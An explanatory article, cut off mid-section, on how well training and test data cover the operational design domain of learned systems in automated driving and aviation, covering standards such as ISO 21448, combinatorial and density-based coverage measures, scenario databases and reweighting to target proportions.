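# How well training data covers an operational domain, and why rare cases cannot all be anticipated

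## What is an operational design domain, and when does data cover it?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include the kind of road, the weather, the time of day and the surrounding traffic. Engineers in aviation and other fields have since adopted it. The ODD matters particularly for systems that learn from data, because developers train and test them on separate sets of examples, then release them into a domain with far more variety than any collection can hold. Data coverage is how well the examples represent that domain. Common conditions are fairly easy to cover, and most of the difficulty comes from rare ones, such as a horse on a motorway or a road sign that only one region uses.

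The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, the standard behind the familiar levels 0 to 5 of driving automation. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) an ODD means the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, place and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The list is open-ended. One of the standard's own examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A town shuttle might have an ODD like this:

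- one fixed loop of urban streets, 4 km long
- daylight only
- speeds up to 30 km/h
- dry weather or rain, but no snow or fog
- mixed traffic with cars, cyclists and pedestrians

An automated driving system may have to operate briefly outside its written ODD. SAE International describes a motorway system whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by using other sensors, a digital map or the vehicle ahead. If they stay obscured for longer, it prompts the user to take over. Data for such a system therefore has to include some conditions just beyond the written limits.

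Experts usually write the ODD early in development, before much data exists. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides the ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which states how the parameters depend on one another. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. The ranges are often easy to state, but the dependencies can be almost impossible to state beforehand, especially when they involve weather, so the description is often incomplete.

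### Why a learned model needs data from the whole domain

Engineers write down what ordinary software should do in each condition, but they don't write such instructions for a learned model. They choose an architecture and a loss function (a formula that scores wrong answers), and a training algorithm adjusts the model until the loss on the training examples is low. The examples determine the model's behaviour only where there are examples, and a great many functions that fit them equally well behave differently elsewhere. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that two models with the same measured performance can therefore have quite different weaknesses. The paper, written by engineers at Bosch, is about the deep neural networks that turn camera images and other sensor data into a picture of the traffic. According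 to the paper, a network may well handle a single unfamiliar input correctly, but a steady supply of them makes errors more likely.

Developers commonly justify their trust in a finite sample by assuming that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that one example carries no information about the next. Identically distributed means that every example comes from the same probability distribution, and for the purpose of prediction this must also be the distribution the system will meet in operation. Training lowers the average loss over n examples,

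R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct label and ℓ the loss. If developers compute the same average on fresh i.i.d. examples, it approaches the expected loss in operation as n grows.

Road data rarely meets the assumption that examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so a million frames amount to far fewer than a million independent examples. If frames from one drive appear in both the training set and the test set, the test result becomes unreliable. The distribution also changes over time. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many data sets, so a detector would generally classify them as pedestrians.

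Even on a perfect i.i.d. sample, the average loss can misrepresent risk because it weights every example equally, whereas safety engineers typically calculate risk as exposure times severity. A rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent event with minor ones. Developers can account for severity by weighting the loss function or by collecting extra examples of dangerous conditions. Collecting extra examples deliberately makes the training data differ from the operational distribution.

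### The ODD distribution and the sensor data distribution

The word "distribution" has so far meant two things. The ODD distribution describes how often each describable condition, object or event occurs in the domain. For example, it might rain on one in ten of the shuttle's trips, and wheelchair users might cross far less often than people on foot. The sensor data distribution describes how often each raw input, such as a particular array of pixels, reaches the model. It depends on the state of the world and is written P(x, y | w), the probability of a sensor input x with label y given the properties w of the world at that moment.

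The sensor data distribution can change while the ODD distribution stays the same. If the operator fits the shuttle with a new camera, the pixels change but the streets and the weather do not. Similarly, a lidar and a camera on the same vehicle have different sensor data distributions but share one ODD distribution. When scooters arrive in town, both distributions change. For each distribution, Abrecht and colleagues also distinguish the population, meaning everything that occurs in the domain, from the sample, which is all that developers ever have.

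This matters for coverage because engineers plan in terms of objects and situations, while the network receives pixels. People can describe the ODD distribution in words, at least roughly, but they can't write out the sensor data distribution because the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. Developers can use the ODD description to decide where and when to record, and rely on the recordings to capture low-level variety that no one specified. Abrecht and colleagues therefore suggest recording in many real situations rather than relying on a test track or synthetic images.

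### Completeness and representativeness

Collected data can fall short of an ODD by missing parts of it or by containing every part in the wrong proportions. Completeness is the extent to which the data contains every required combination of conditions at least once, and representativeness is how closely the frequency of each combination matches its frequency in operation.

Suppose the shuttle's developers describe its domain by two attributes, weather and place, each with two possible values. That gives four combinations, or cells. Two teams each collect twenty images.

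| Cell | Share of operation | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, open road | 70% | 5 | 14 |
| Dry, junction | 20% | 5 | 4 |
| Rain, open road | 8% | 5 | 2 |
| Rain, junction | 2% | 5 | 0 |

Team A's data is complete but unrepresentative, while Team B's is incomplete but about as representative as twenty images can be. Suppose both teams test a model that fails on every image of a junction in rain and is right on everything else. Its true accuracy in operation is 98 per cent, but Team A measures 75 per cent and Team B measures 100 per cent. If Team A knows how often each combination of conditions occurs in operation, it can weight its results accordingly and get 98 per cent. Team B can't correct its result this way because it has no images of junctions in rain.

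Larger samples help cover common cells but can still miss rare ones. If a condition occurs on one trip in 10,000, an i.i.d. sample of 10,000 trips has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A representative sample is therefore likely to lack some rare cases. Deliberately adding them makes the data less representative, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that the additions may affect performance on other cases.

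Four cells describe a town very coarsely, and a filled cell can still lack many rare cases. Some of these cases are semantic, meaning the content itself is new, such as an unknown object or a known kind of object in an unknown form. Others are non-semantic, meaning familiar content looks new in the sensor data, such as a pedestrian in the glare of a low sun.

### From a gap in the data to a hazard on the road

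*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448; ISO, 2022) contains the automotive industry's standard model of how a case absent from the data can combine with other conditions to cause an accident. The standard concerns hazards that arise when no component has broken and the software has no fault of the usual kind. The system does what its developers built it to do, but that is inadequate for the situation.

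The model has four links. Abrecht and colleagues apply it to a stop sign of a kind that the training data does not contain:

1. A triggering condition is a specific condition of the driving scenario that sets the chain off. Here it is the appearance of the unfamiliar sign.
2. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or in the performance of the system, and the triggering condition activates it. Here the network fails to generalise to signs unlike those in its training data.
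3. An output insufficiency is the wrong result that one element then delivers. Here the network does not classify the sign correctly.
4. Hazardous behaviour is what the whole vehicle does as a consequence. Here it fails to stop.

A wrong output does not always lead to a hazard. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also requires a stop, the vehicle still stops. The same wrong output can also have a different source. Someone might stick an adversarial patch, a pattern built to mislead neural networks, on or near an ordinary stop sign and cause the network to miss the sign, even though the training data contains thousands of examples of it. The source is then brittleness, a tendency to react strongly to small changes in the input. Collecting more kinds of stop sign would not fix brittleness, but it might fix the error if the sign was missing from the data. This is why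 Abrecht and colleagues want engineers to look for sources first rather than start from wrong outputs.

Sometimes the gap starts in the description of the domain. ISO's draft standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. If the specification omits a sign, a team that checks its data against the specification will not notice if the data lacks that sign too.

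Abrecht and colleagues use the term "safety concern" for a source of functional insufficiencies in a neural network. They list fourteen safety concerns and group them by origin.

| Origin | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open-world context | Limited specifiability of the ODD; insufficient coverage of the ODD; distributional shift over time |
| Data and its preparation | Leakage between data sets; poor labels; data biases; domain mismatch |
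| Characteristics of the network | Idiosyncrasies of model building; difficulty of quantifying uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation; evaluation that ignores safety relevance; unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail |

Six of these concerns relate directly to coverage. Two of them, insufficient coverage and rare cases, are clear from their names. Limited specifiability means that developers cannot fully describe what the data should cover, and shift over time means that coverage can worsen after release. Data biases include imbalances in the world itself and those caused by choices such as where to record. Domain mismatch arises when the data comes from another region, another camera or a simulator. Two other concerns can hide gaps in coverage. Leakage makes test results unreliable,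 and an average over many easy test cases can hide failures on hard ones.

The list grew out of a 2020 list of nine entries. One of those entries was that the data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world. After discussions with safety experts, Abrecht and colleagues split that entry into four: limited specifiability, insufficient coverage, data biases and domain mismatch. The split seems useful because the four problems call for different work. For example, collecting more data can improve coverage, but it can't make the ODD fully describable. The list gives practitioners' ordering of the problems and includes no measurements of how much each contributes to accidents.

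ISO 21448 adds a second classification, which sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The 2021 draft numbers the known hazardous scenarios as Area 2 and the unknown hazardous ones as Area 3. The unfamiliar stop sign begins in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 once a test drive has recorded it and engineers have observed the failure, and it joins the known harmless scenarios once they have corrected the failure. A strange sign that the vehicle happens to treat correctly, and that no engineer has noticed, belongs with the unknown harmless scenarios. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-development standards body ASAM, describes two resulting aims. Developers should prove that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and show that unknown unsafe scenarios are sufficiently unlikely.

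In this scheme, whether a condition is known is separate from whether it is present in the data. Engineers may know about horses on motorways but have no recording of one, and their data may contain an odd vehicle that nobody has noticed or labelled. Counting cells can reveal known conditions that lack data, but not an attribute that nobody thought of.

### The data-centric domain in aviation

Road engineers generally use scenarios to work through an ODD. A scenario is a series of snapshots within a chosen part of the ODD's parameter ranges. In an example from Christensen and colleagues, driving at night in rain restricts the time to between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and the precipitation to above zero. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data points instead.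 It treats the domain as a region in a space of parameters and sorts each point by its relation to that region. The parameters are grouped into environmental ones, such as air temperature or the blur of a camera image; operational ones, such as altitude and speed; and system health, which covers wear and failed parts. Each parameter has a range and, where relevant, a distribution of how often its values occur.

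Engineers allocate part of an aircraft's operational domain to the component that contains the learned model and the processing before and after it. They then allocate part of the component's domain to the model itself. In the paper's example, a component for takeoff has a domain from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach is airspeed divided by the local speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Takeoff data from below sea level is too scarce for training, so the engineers end the model's domain at sea level and leave lower altitudes to other parts of the component. This shrinks the model's domain to fit the data, much as a shuttle operator could suspend service in rain.

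Kaakai and colleagues define six categories of data:

| Category | Meaning | Example for the takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain and correct under the requirements | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | At a corner of the parameter ranges; feasible or infeasible | Feasible: Mach 0.4 at sea level. Infeasible: Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where no runway exists |
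| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside only because of an error in data handling | The same outlier, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside by the chosen parameters, but outside if engineers had added a missing one | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, with air temperature left out of the description |

"Corner case" has a geometric sense here, whereas in the driving literature it usually means a rare or unusual case that may defeat the system. The written definition is a little loose. It requires at least one parameter at its limit, which would include edge cases, but the examples all have two parameters at their limits. A case's category also depends on the layer. Mach 0.1 at sea level lies on the boundary of the model's domain but well inside the domain of the component around it.

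Outliers can show that engineers defined the domain too narrowly. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the component is to serve them, engineers have to raise its limit, perhaps to Mach 0.5, and add data for the new region. Novelties are harder to handle because they involve a parameter the engineers left out. A data set could cover every combination of altitude and speed ranges, and so appear complete, yet contain no takeoffs in very warm air. Monitoring during flight may not help, because if engineers could detect the missing feature, they would already have made it a parameter. Kaakai and colleagues hope to address this with a thorough search for parameters during development and checks on the model's output.

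Their notional flight envelope has only two parameters, both numerical, so its boundary is easy to draw. A street scene can't be described with so few parameters. They also noted in 2023 that aviation standards had no process yet for verifying that data covers a domain of this kind.

Christensen and colleagues derive the domain from recorded data. They first merge near-duplicate records, keeping the number of merged records as evidence of coverage, though this number doesn't affect the domain's shape. They then place a bell-shaped function αᵢ around each recorded condition, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions into α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)) and count a condition x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a set threshold. Data covers such a domain almost by construction, but the boundary doesn't show how often each condition occurs, and developers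 still have to establish that the system will stay inside it once in service.

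## How is it counted which conditions the data contains?

Developers measure completeness by dividing the ODD into cells, tagging each example with the cell it belongs to, and counting the cells that have at least one example. The shuttle's table had four cells, but a realistic domain has far too many to fill, so most measures count something smaller.

### From a written domain to a table of cells

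Developers first choose the attributes. For road vehicles they can start from a published taxonomy, such as the international standard ISO 34503 or the British specification BSI PAS 1883. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, use ISO 34503 for an aircraft system that detects the runway in camera images. They adopt its distinction between scenery elements, which stay fixed, and dynamic elements, which move, such as other aircraft. They treat conditions such as weather as further parameters. An ontology helps developers exclude combinations of conditions that can't occur, such as snow at 30 °C.

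Engineers often have to translate the attributes in a written ODD into properties they can check in an image. Cappi and colleagues describe the landing approach by six parameters, including the distance to the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and the aircraft's roll (10 degrees either way). From these they calculate where the runway can appear in the image. They suggest translating weather into contrast and brightness. They also note that the full list of operating conditions could be infinite, depending on the level of detail, so engineers have to restrict it. Their first tool for rendering synthetic images could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they limited the ODD to clear daylight. Such a restriction raises completeness even though no images are added. They later added a flight simulator that made the restriction unnecessary.

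Next, developers divide each attribute into values. Some attributes have obvious values, such as junction or open road, but developers have to split a continuous quantity like rainfall into ranges, and there is rarely a natural place to split it. Coarser ranges make the same data look more complete. If the only values are dry and wet, one drive in drizzle is enough for "wet" to count as covered. If there are five values from dry to torrential, the same drive leaves three heavier kinds of rain uncovered.

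People then tag the data by looking at each image, or software tags it using maps, weather records and sensor readings. Simulated images come with tags because engineers set the conditions.

Finally, developers decide how many examples a cell needs to count as filled. Most formulas require one, which is very few for a learned model. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) contains draft guidelines from a group of rail, aerospace and automotive engineers. It calls for sufficient examples of every operational situation, but adds that it is difficult to determine exactly how many a model needs.

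### Counting pairs and triples

Suppose a domain has ten attributes with five values each. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 full combinations, and each image shows one of them. Even a million images, each showing a different combination, would leave about 90 per cent of the combinations uncovered.

Combinatorial coverage avoids this by counting smaller combinations. For n attributes with v values each, there are C(n, t) × vᵗ combinations of t values from t different attributes, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes out of n. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which gives 1,125 in total. An image of rain at night on a motorway covers three of these: rain and night, rain and motorway, and night and motorway. An image with a value for all ten attributes covers 45.

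| Unit of counting | Number in the domain | Number one image fills |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 50 | 10 |
| Pairs of values | 1,125 | 45 |
| Triples of values | 15,000 | 120 |
| Full combinations | 9,765,625 | 1 |

The t-way coverage of a data set D is then

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that occur in the data and Uₜ is the set of valid ones in the domain. Since one image fills 45 pairs, 25 images is the least that could fill all 1,125. The true minimum is somewhat higher because images inevitably repeat some pairs. For triples the bound is 125 images.

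These small numbers make the method practical. Engineers call a list of tests that contains every t-way combination a covering array. In an example from a 2012 presentation on NASA's website, 13 tests contain all 960 three-way combinations of values for ten two-valued parameters, whereas exhaustive testing would take 1,024 tests. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) applies the idea to driving data and reports that the number of examples needed to cover every pair of attribute values grows only polynomially with the number of attributes, while the number of full combinations grows exponentially.

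A small example shows what a count of pairs adds to a count of single values. It has the same numbers as one by Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, with driving conditions in place of letters:

| Image | Rain | Junction | Cyclist | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

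Each attribute takes both of its values somewhere in the images, so coverage of single values is 100 per cent. The images contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79 per cent. The five missing pairs are rain at a junction, rain with a cyclist, rain without a bus, a junction without a cyclist, and a cyclist away from a junction. Junction and cyclist have the lowest coverage of any pair of attributes, with only two of their four combinations present. Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report this minimum as well as the average, because a good average can hide very poor coverage of one pair of attributes.

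A missing pair can also mislead a model in training. In these four images, a junction always appears with a cyclist, so a model could use either as a sign of the other. The *Dataset Definition Standard* gives a similar example of a pet image dataset in which every cat is indoors beside a food bowl and every dog is outdoors against a green background. A model could tell the cats from the dogs by their surroundings.

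When engineers choose tests by judgement, they often miss some pairs of values. Kuhn and colleagues found that some pairs were missing from a set of nearly 7,500 tests that engineers had written for a NASA mission's spacecraft software. They also cite an analysis of hand-written tests at the train maker Bombardier Transportation, in which the tests covered an average of 78.6 per cent of pairs, 57 per cent of triples and only 13 per cent of combinations of six.

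Once developers know the gaps, they can choose data that fills several at once. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) treats this as a hitting-set problem, a search for the fewest new items that together fill every gap on a list. It also notes that filling every gap may not be practical because there are so many combinations.

Some formulas merge the counts into one score. For simulated driving tests, *WM-Cov* (2026) uses

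Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair,

where Cov_d is the share of values covered for one attribute d, w_d is the weight of that attribute, Cov_pair is the coverage of selected pairs, and α sets the balance between the two. Engineers choose the weights, and different weights can rank the same two data sets differently.

Measured coverage also depends on which combinations count as valid. Kuhn and colleagues describe a small driving simulation that contains snow under cloud and dry weather under sun, but no snow under sun. If engineers assume that every relevant combination already appears somewhere in their data, coverage is 100 per cent by definition. If they assume that snow under sun will eventually occur, its absence is a gap in coverage.

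### How many conditions a failure needs

Counting pairs is enough only if no failure requires more than two conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes a program that fails only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, which a test of all pairs could detect. If every failure involves t or fewer factors, testing all t-way combinations is in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing. This reasoning draws on NIST's finding that one or two factors caused most of the software failures it studied, and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule.

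The evidence comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six early studies, on medical devices, a browser, a server, a NASA database, network security and an aircraft collision-avoidance module. In each study, the largest number of factors involved in any failure was between four and six. The collision-avoidance study used errors that researchers inserted deliberately, and NIST calls the evidence as a whole "certainly not conclusive". A later tutorial by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, added more programs and also reported no failure involving more than six factors.

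There is less reason to expect such a limit in a neural network. SBA Research's tutorial suggests that the pattern in software comes from how programmers write code. In 7,685 branching statements from avionics software, the number of conditions per statement followed a distribution similar to the number of factors per fault. A network has no branching statements written by programmers, and its errors can depend on many pixels at once. A single test is also weaker evidence for a network, because a detector can recognise one pedestrian in the rain and miss the next, while a conventional program that passes a test will normally pass it again. Cody, Lanus and colleagues therefore warn in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) that testing each combination once may be inadequate.

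Road accidents can involve several conditions at once. *Assured Autonomy*, Kuhn's presentation to the US nuclear regulator, gives two examples. In one, a vehicle's camera missed a white truck against a bright sky, a combination of two factors. In the other, sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun, which makes at least three.

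The ten-attribute domain has 131,250 combinations of four values, and each image contains 210 of them. Fifty well-chosen images might cover every pair of values, but they would contain at most 8 per cent of the four-value combinations. If a failure requires four particular values together, the data will probably lack that combination even though pairwise coverage is 100 per cent. Raising t to four would reveal the gap, but full coverage would then require at least 625 images. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes that engineers typically supplement covering arrays with other techniques, such as random sampling, because a fault may depend on more than t factors.

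Pairwise coverage still seems a useful minimum, and Europe's aviation regulator anticipates its use for learned systems. If any pair of conditions is missing, the data has a definite gap, but having every pair is much weaker evidence about how the model will behave.

### Comparing one data set with another

Developers sometimes want to know whether a model trained in one place will work in another. They can then compare two data sets directly, without deciding what the whole domain contains. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a combinatorial measure for this purpose. If S is the training data and T the data from the new place, set-difference coverage is

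SDCCₜ(T, S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|,

the share of combinations in T that never occur in S. It is 0 when the training data contains every combination found in the new place and 1 when it contains none. Unlike ordinary coverage, a lower number is better.

Kuhn presents an example of detecting aeroplanes in satellite images of California. The southern set had 21,151 images and the northern set 10,849, both described by twelve features with three values each. A model trained on the larger southern set performed worse on northern images, but a model trained on the smaller northern set had no such drop on southern images. This result is consistent with the difference in pairwise coverage. Of the pairs of feature values in the northern images, 12 per cent were missing from the southern set, while only 2 per cent of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. Variety may have mattered more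 than volume here, though a single comparison between two regions can't rule out the effect of other differences between them.

### Volumes, balls and densities

For numerical parameters such as altitude and speed, developers can measure how much of the parameter space their data occupies without dividing the range into cells. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Hirschle's comparison of such measures.

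The simplest measure of coverage uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses all the data points. Coverage is the hull's volume divided by the volume of the domain. A new point inside the hull doesn't increase coverage, even if it lies in a large empty area. With two parameters, four recordings at the corners of a rectangular domain give 100 per cent coverage but leave the interior untested. The measure also scales poorly as the number of parameters grows. A box-shaped domain with 20 parameters has 1,048,576 corners, and the hull fills the box only if the data contains all of them.

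Another measure places a ball, or hypersphere in more than three dimensions, around each data point and adds up the volumes. This measure takes interior points into account, but it counts space more than once where balls overlap. Hirschle found that it can overestimate coverage and give values above 1, depending on the radius. Choosing a good radius gets harder as parameters are added. The largest circle that fits in a square fills 79 per cent of it, while the largest ball that fits in a ten-dimensional cube fills about 0.25 per cent. With many parameters, small balls therefore cover almost none of the domain, and larger ones overlap and extend outside it.

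Kernel density estimation replaces each ball with a smooth bump that is highest at the data point and fades with distance. Adding the bumps gives an estimate of how densely the data fills each part of the domain, and low values mark the gaps. Christensen and colleagues used similar bell-shaped functions to draw the boundary of an ODD. Hirschle's version of the method was the most promising of the measures Stefani and colleagues describe, because it scaled better and could show where coverage was low.

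Kernel density estimation still needs a great deal of data in high dimensions. Under the usual assumptions about smoothness, cutting the mean squared error of the estimate tenfold takes about 18 times as much data with one parameter and about 3,000 times as much with ten. The result also depends on the width of the bump placed on each recording, since wide bumps can hide a gap in the data and narrow ones make the space between any two recordings look like a gap. With ten or more parameters, the density is probably most useful when estimated for a few of them at a time, but missing combinations can then go undetected again.

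### Learned embeddings and neurons

None of these measures works directly on camera images, because an image has too many pixels. Developers can instead use an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers that a neural network calculates from the image, usually so that similar images get similar numbers. They can then divide the embedding space into regions and count how many contain at least one image.

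Cody and colleagues tested a combination of named attributes and an embedding on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright digits, then rotated 10,000 images by between 15 and 90 degrees. They described every image by four attributes: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and its region in the embedding. To define the regions, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, reduced its output to two dimensions and divided the result into 25 squares. An image counted as covered if all six pairs of its attribute values occurred in the upright images.

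| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on images with an unseen pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the classifier did worse on images with an unseen pair, so the measure identified harder cases. But it did not capture most of the drop in accuracy. At 90 degrees, the classifier was wrong on 79 per cent of the images that counted as fully covered.

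The overall figures are also less clear than this table suggests. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent, but the share of pairs in the rotated images that were new to the classifier stayed between 5 and 10 per cent, with no steady trend. The share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images did rise steadily, from 4 to 28 per cent. This rise suggests that the two sets differed, but it doesn't show which new images the classifier would get wrong.

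Coverage may be more informative when it is measured on a better embedding. Metric learning trains a network to place examples with the same label close together and those with different labels far apart. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, found that metric learning made coverage a better predictor of classification error.

Neuron coverage applies the same idea inside the network under test. In its basic form, it is the share of artificial neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold. It was inspired by conventional software testing, where engineers check that their tests have run every statement of the code, because a statement that never ran may contain an undetected fault. A neuron, however, has no separate task that a test can confirm. A test set can also activate every neuron and still lack a relevant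 condition, such as the presence of a horse.

The evidence that neuron coverage correlates with faults is weak. Kuhn calls it an indirect measure whose relation to accuracy is unclear. Cody and colleagues report that Li and colleagues found no correlation between neuron coverage and errors on natural inputs. Li and colleagues also argued that dividing activations into ranges creates a space with few natural inputs and many adversarial ones, so a tester can raise the score with images no camera would record. Cody and colleagues dispute the lack of correlation, citing their digit experiment, but that experiment measured coverage of the data and so provides little support for neuron coverage.

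### Collecting scenarios from the road

Vehicle developers often count scenarios, such as a car cutting in ahead, because a single image doesn't show how a situation develops. They extract these from recorded drives and store them in a database for later tests. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of a system's ODD. In a poster with the same title, Buermann, de Gelder and Op den Camp distinguish the coverage of the underlying driving data from that of the scenarios selected for tests. This distinction affects what developers do when, for example, they find no cut-in during snow. They have to drive more or simulate one if nobody has recorded it, but fix the extraction software if it missed an existing recording.

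Driving further is an inefficient way to fill a database, because, as *nn-dependability-kit* (2018) notes, the scenarios it brings may be highly repetitive. A classic puzzle in probability, the coupon collector's problem, shows how inefficient. Someone buys packets with one random picture card in each and wants the full series. If there are n equally common cards, the expected number of packets is

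n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

For 100 equally common scenario types, this comes to about 519 observations. The last missing type takes 100 of these observations on average, because by then 99 in 100 are repeats.

Some types of scenario are much rarer than others, and the time it takes to observe every type depends mostly on the rarest. If one type makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, developers need 10,000 observations on average to see it once, and about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. In practice they often need more, because scenarios from the same drive are not independent. Engineers also don't know how many types of scenario a road can produce, whereas a card collector knows how many cards are in the series. To try to get round this, they can estimate the unseen mass, which is the total probability of the types not yet observed, instead of the number of types.

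Tagging the recordings is another bottleneck. In *SCOUT*, a study by Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene. They tagged 90,000 scenes from Nuro's fleet, each 5 to 15 seconds long, with 68 types of traffic conflict from an existing taxonomy of human driving. A largely automated tool built by experts tagged 10,000 of the scenes, and the researchers treated these tags as correct. They used them to fine-tune a large vision-language model, which tagged the other 80,000. Finally, they trained SCOUT, a much smaller model, to reproduce those tags from features that the vehicle's perception software had already computed.

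SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its tags that are right with the share of real conflicts it finds, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. The loss is small for common conflicts, but an average score is a poor guide for rare ones. If a conflict never occurs in 90,000 scenes and the tagger wrongly reports it in one scene in a thousand, the database shows 90 examples in a cell that should be empty. People would have to check the tags in any nearly empty cell, which is feasible because there are few tags to check.

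*Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), a post on Nuro's website, shows a synthetic scene that the company generated from a plain-language description to fill a gap in coverage. This is much quicker than waiting for vehicles to encounter such a scene on the road. But the example is Nuro's description of its own practice, so it is not independent evidence that the method makes its vehicles safer. A synthetic scene can also fill a cell in the ODD without matching what the vehicle's sensors would record under those conditions.

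### Attributes that nobody named

None of these measures can reveal a gap in an attribute that nobody named, such as air temperature in the takeoff example. Suppose the developers of the ten-attribute domain have filled all 1,125 pairs, and someone then points out that road signs differ between regions. Adding region as an eleventh attribute with five values raises the number of pairs to 1,375. If every image comes from the same region, the data fills only 1,175 of them, and coverage drops from 100 to 85 per cent although no image has changed.

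Volumes and densities have the same weakness, because they are calculated only over the chosen parameters. An embedding can capture a difference that nobody has named, such as an unusual texture, but it can't show that a kind of object is missing if no camera has recorded one. An empty region of the embedding may correspond to a street scene that hasn't been recorded or to no possible scene.

In early trials of the digit experiment, Cody and colleagues left out the embedding region, and coverage had no correlation with error. Rotating an image barely changes the remaining attributes, so a rotated 4 appeared as well covered as an upright one. The researchers knew rotation was the problem, so they added the embedding region. Developers of a road vehicle can't do the same for a condition they haven't thought of. They can borrow from longer lists, such as the one Koopman and Fratrik compiled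 for validating autonomous vehicles, but even its compilers write that any such list "is unlikely to be complete".

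## How is it checked that conditions appear in the right proportions?

Even if developers have named every attribute and filled every cell, a test can give the wrong accuracy if the cells appear in the wrong proportions. To check the proportions, developers need to compare their data with a target distribution, which specifies how often each condition should occur.

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) uses a classifier that tells cats from dogs to show how much proportions matter. The classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, and its developer has promised a German customer 90 per cent accuracy. Two testers each choose 1,000 images.

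| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German proportions | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The same classifier passes one test and fails the other, although both test sets contain dogs and cats. A tester who knows that Germany has about three dogs for every four cats can correct the result by weighting the scores for dogs (85) and cats (95) by each animal's share: 3/7 × 85 + 4/7 × 95 = 90.7.

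Weighting can make a score more uncertain, because a few images may then determine most of it. The second tester has only 100 images of cats, but they account for four sevenths of the weighted score. The corrected score is about as uncertain as one from 450 images in the right proportions.

### Adding probabilities to an ontology

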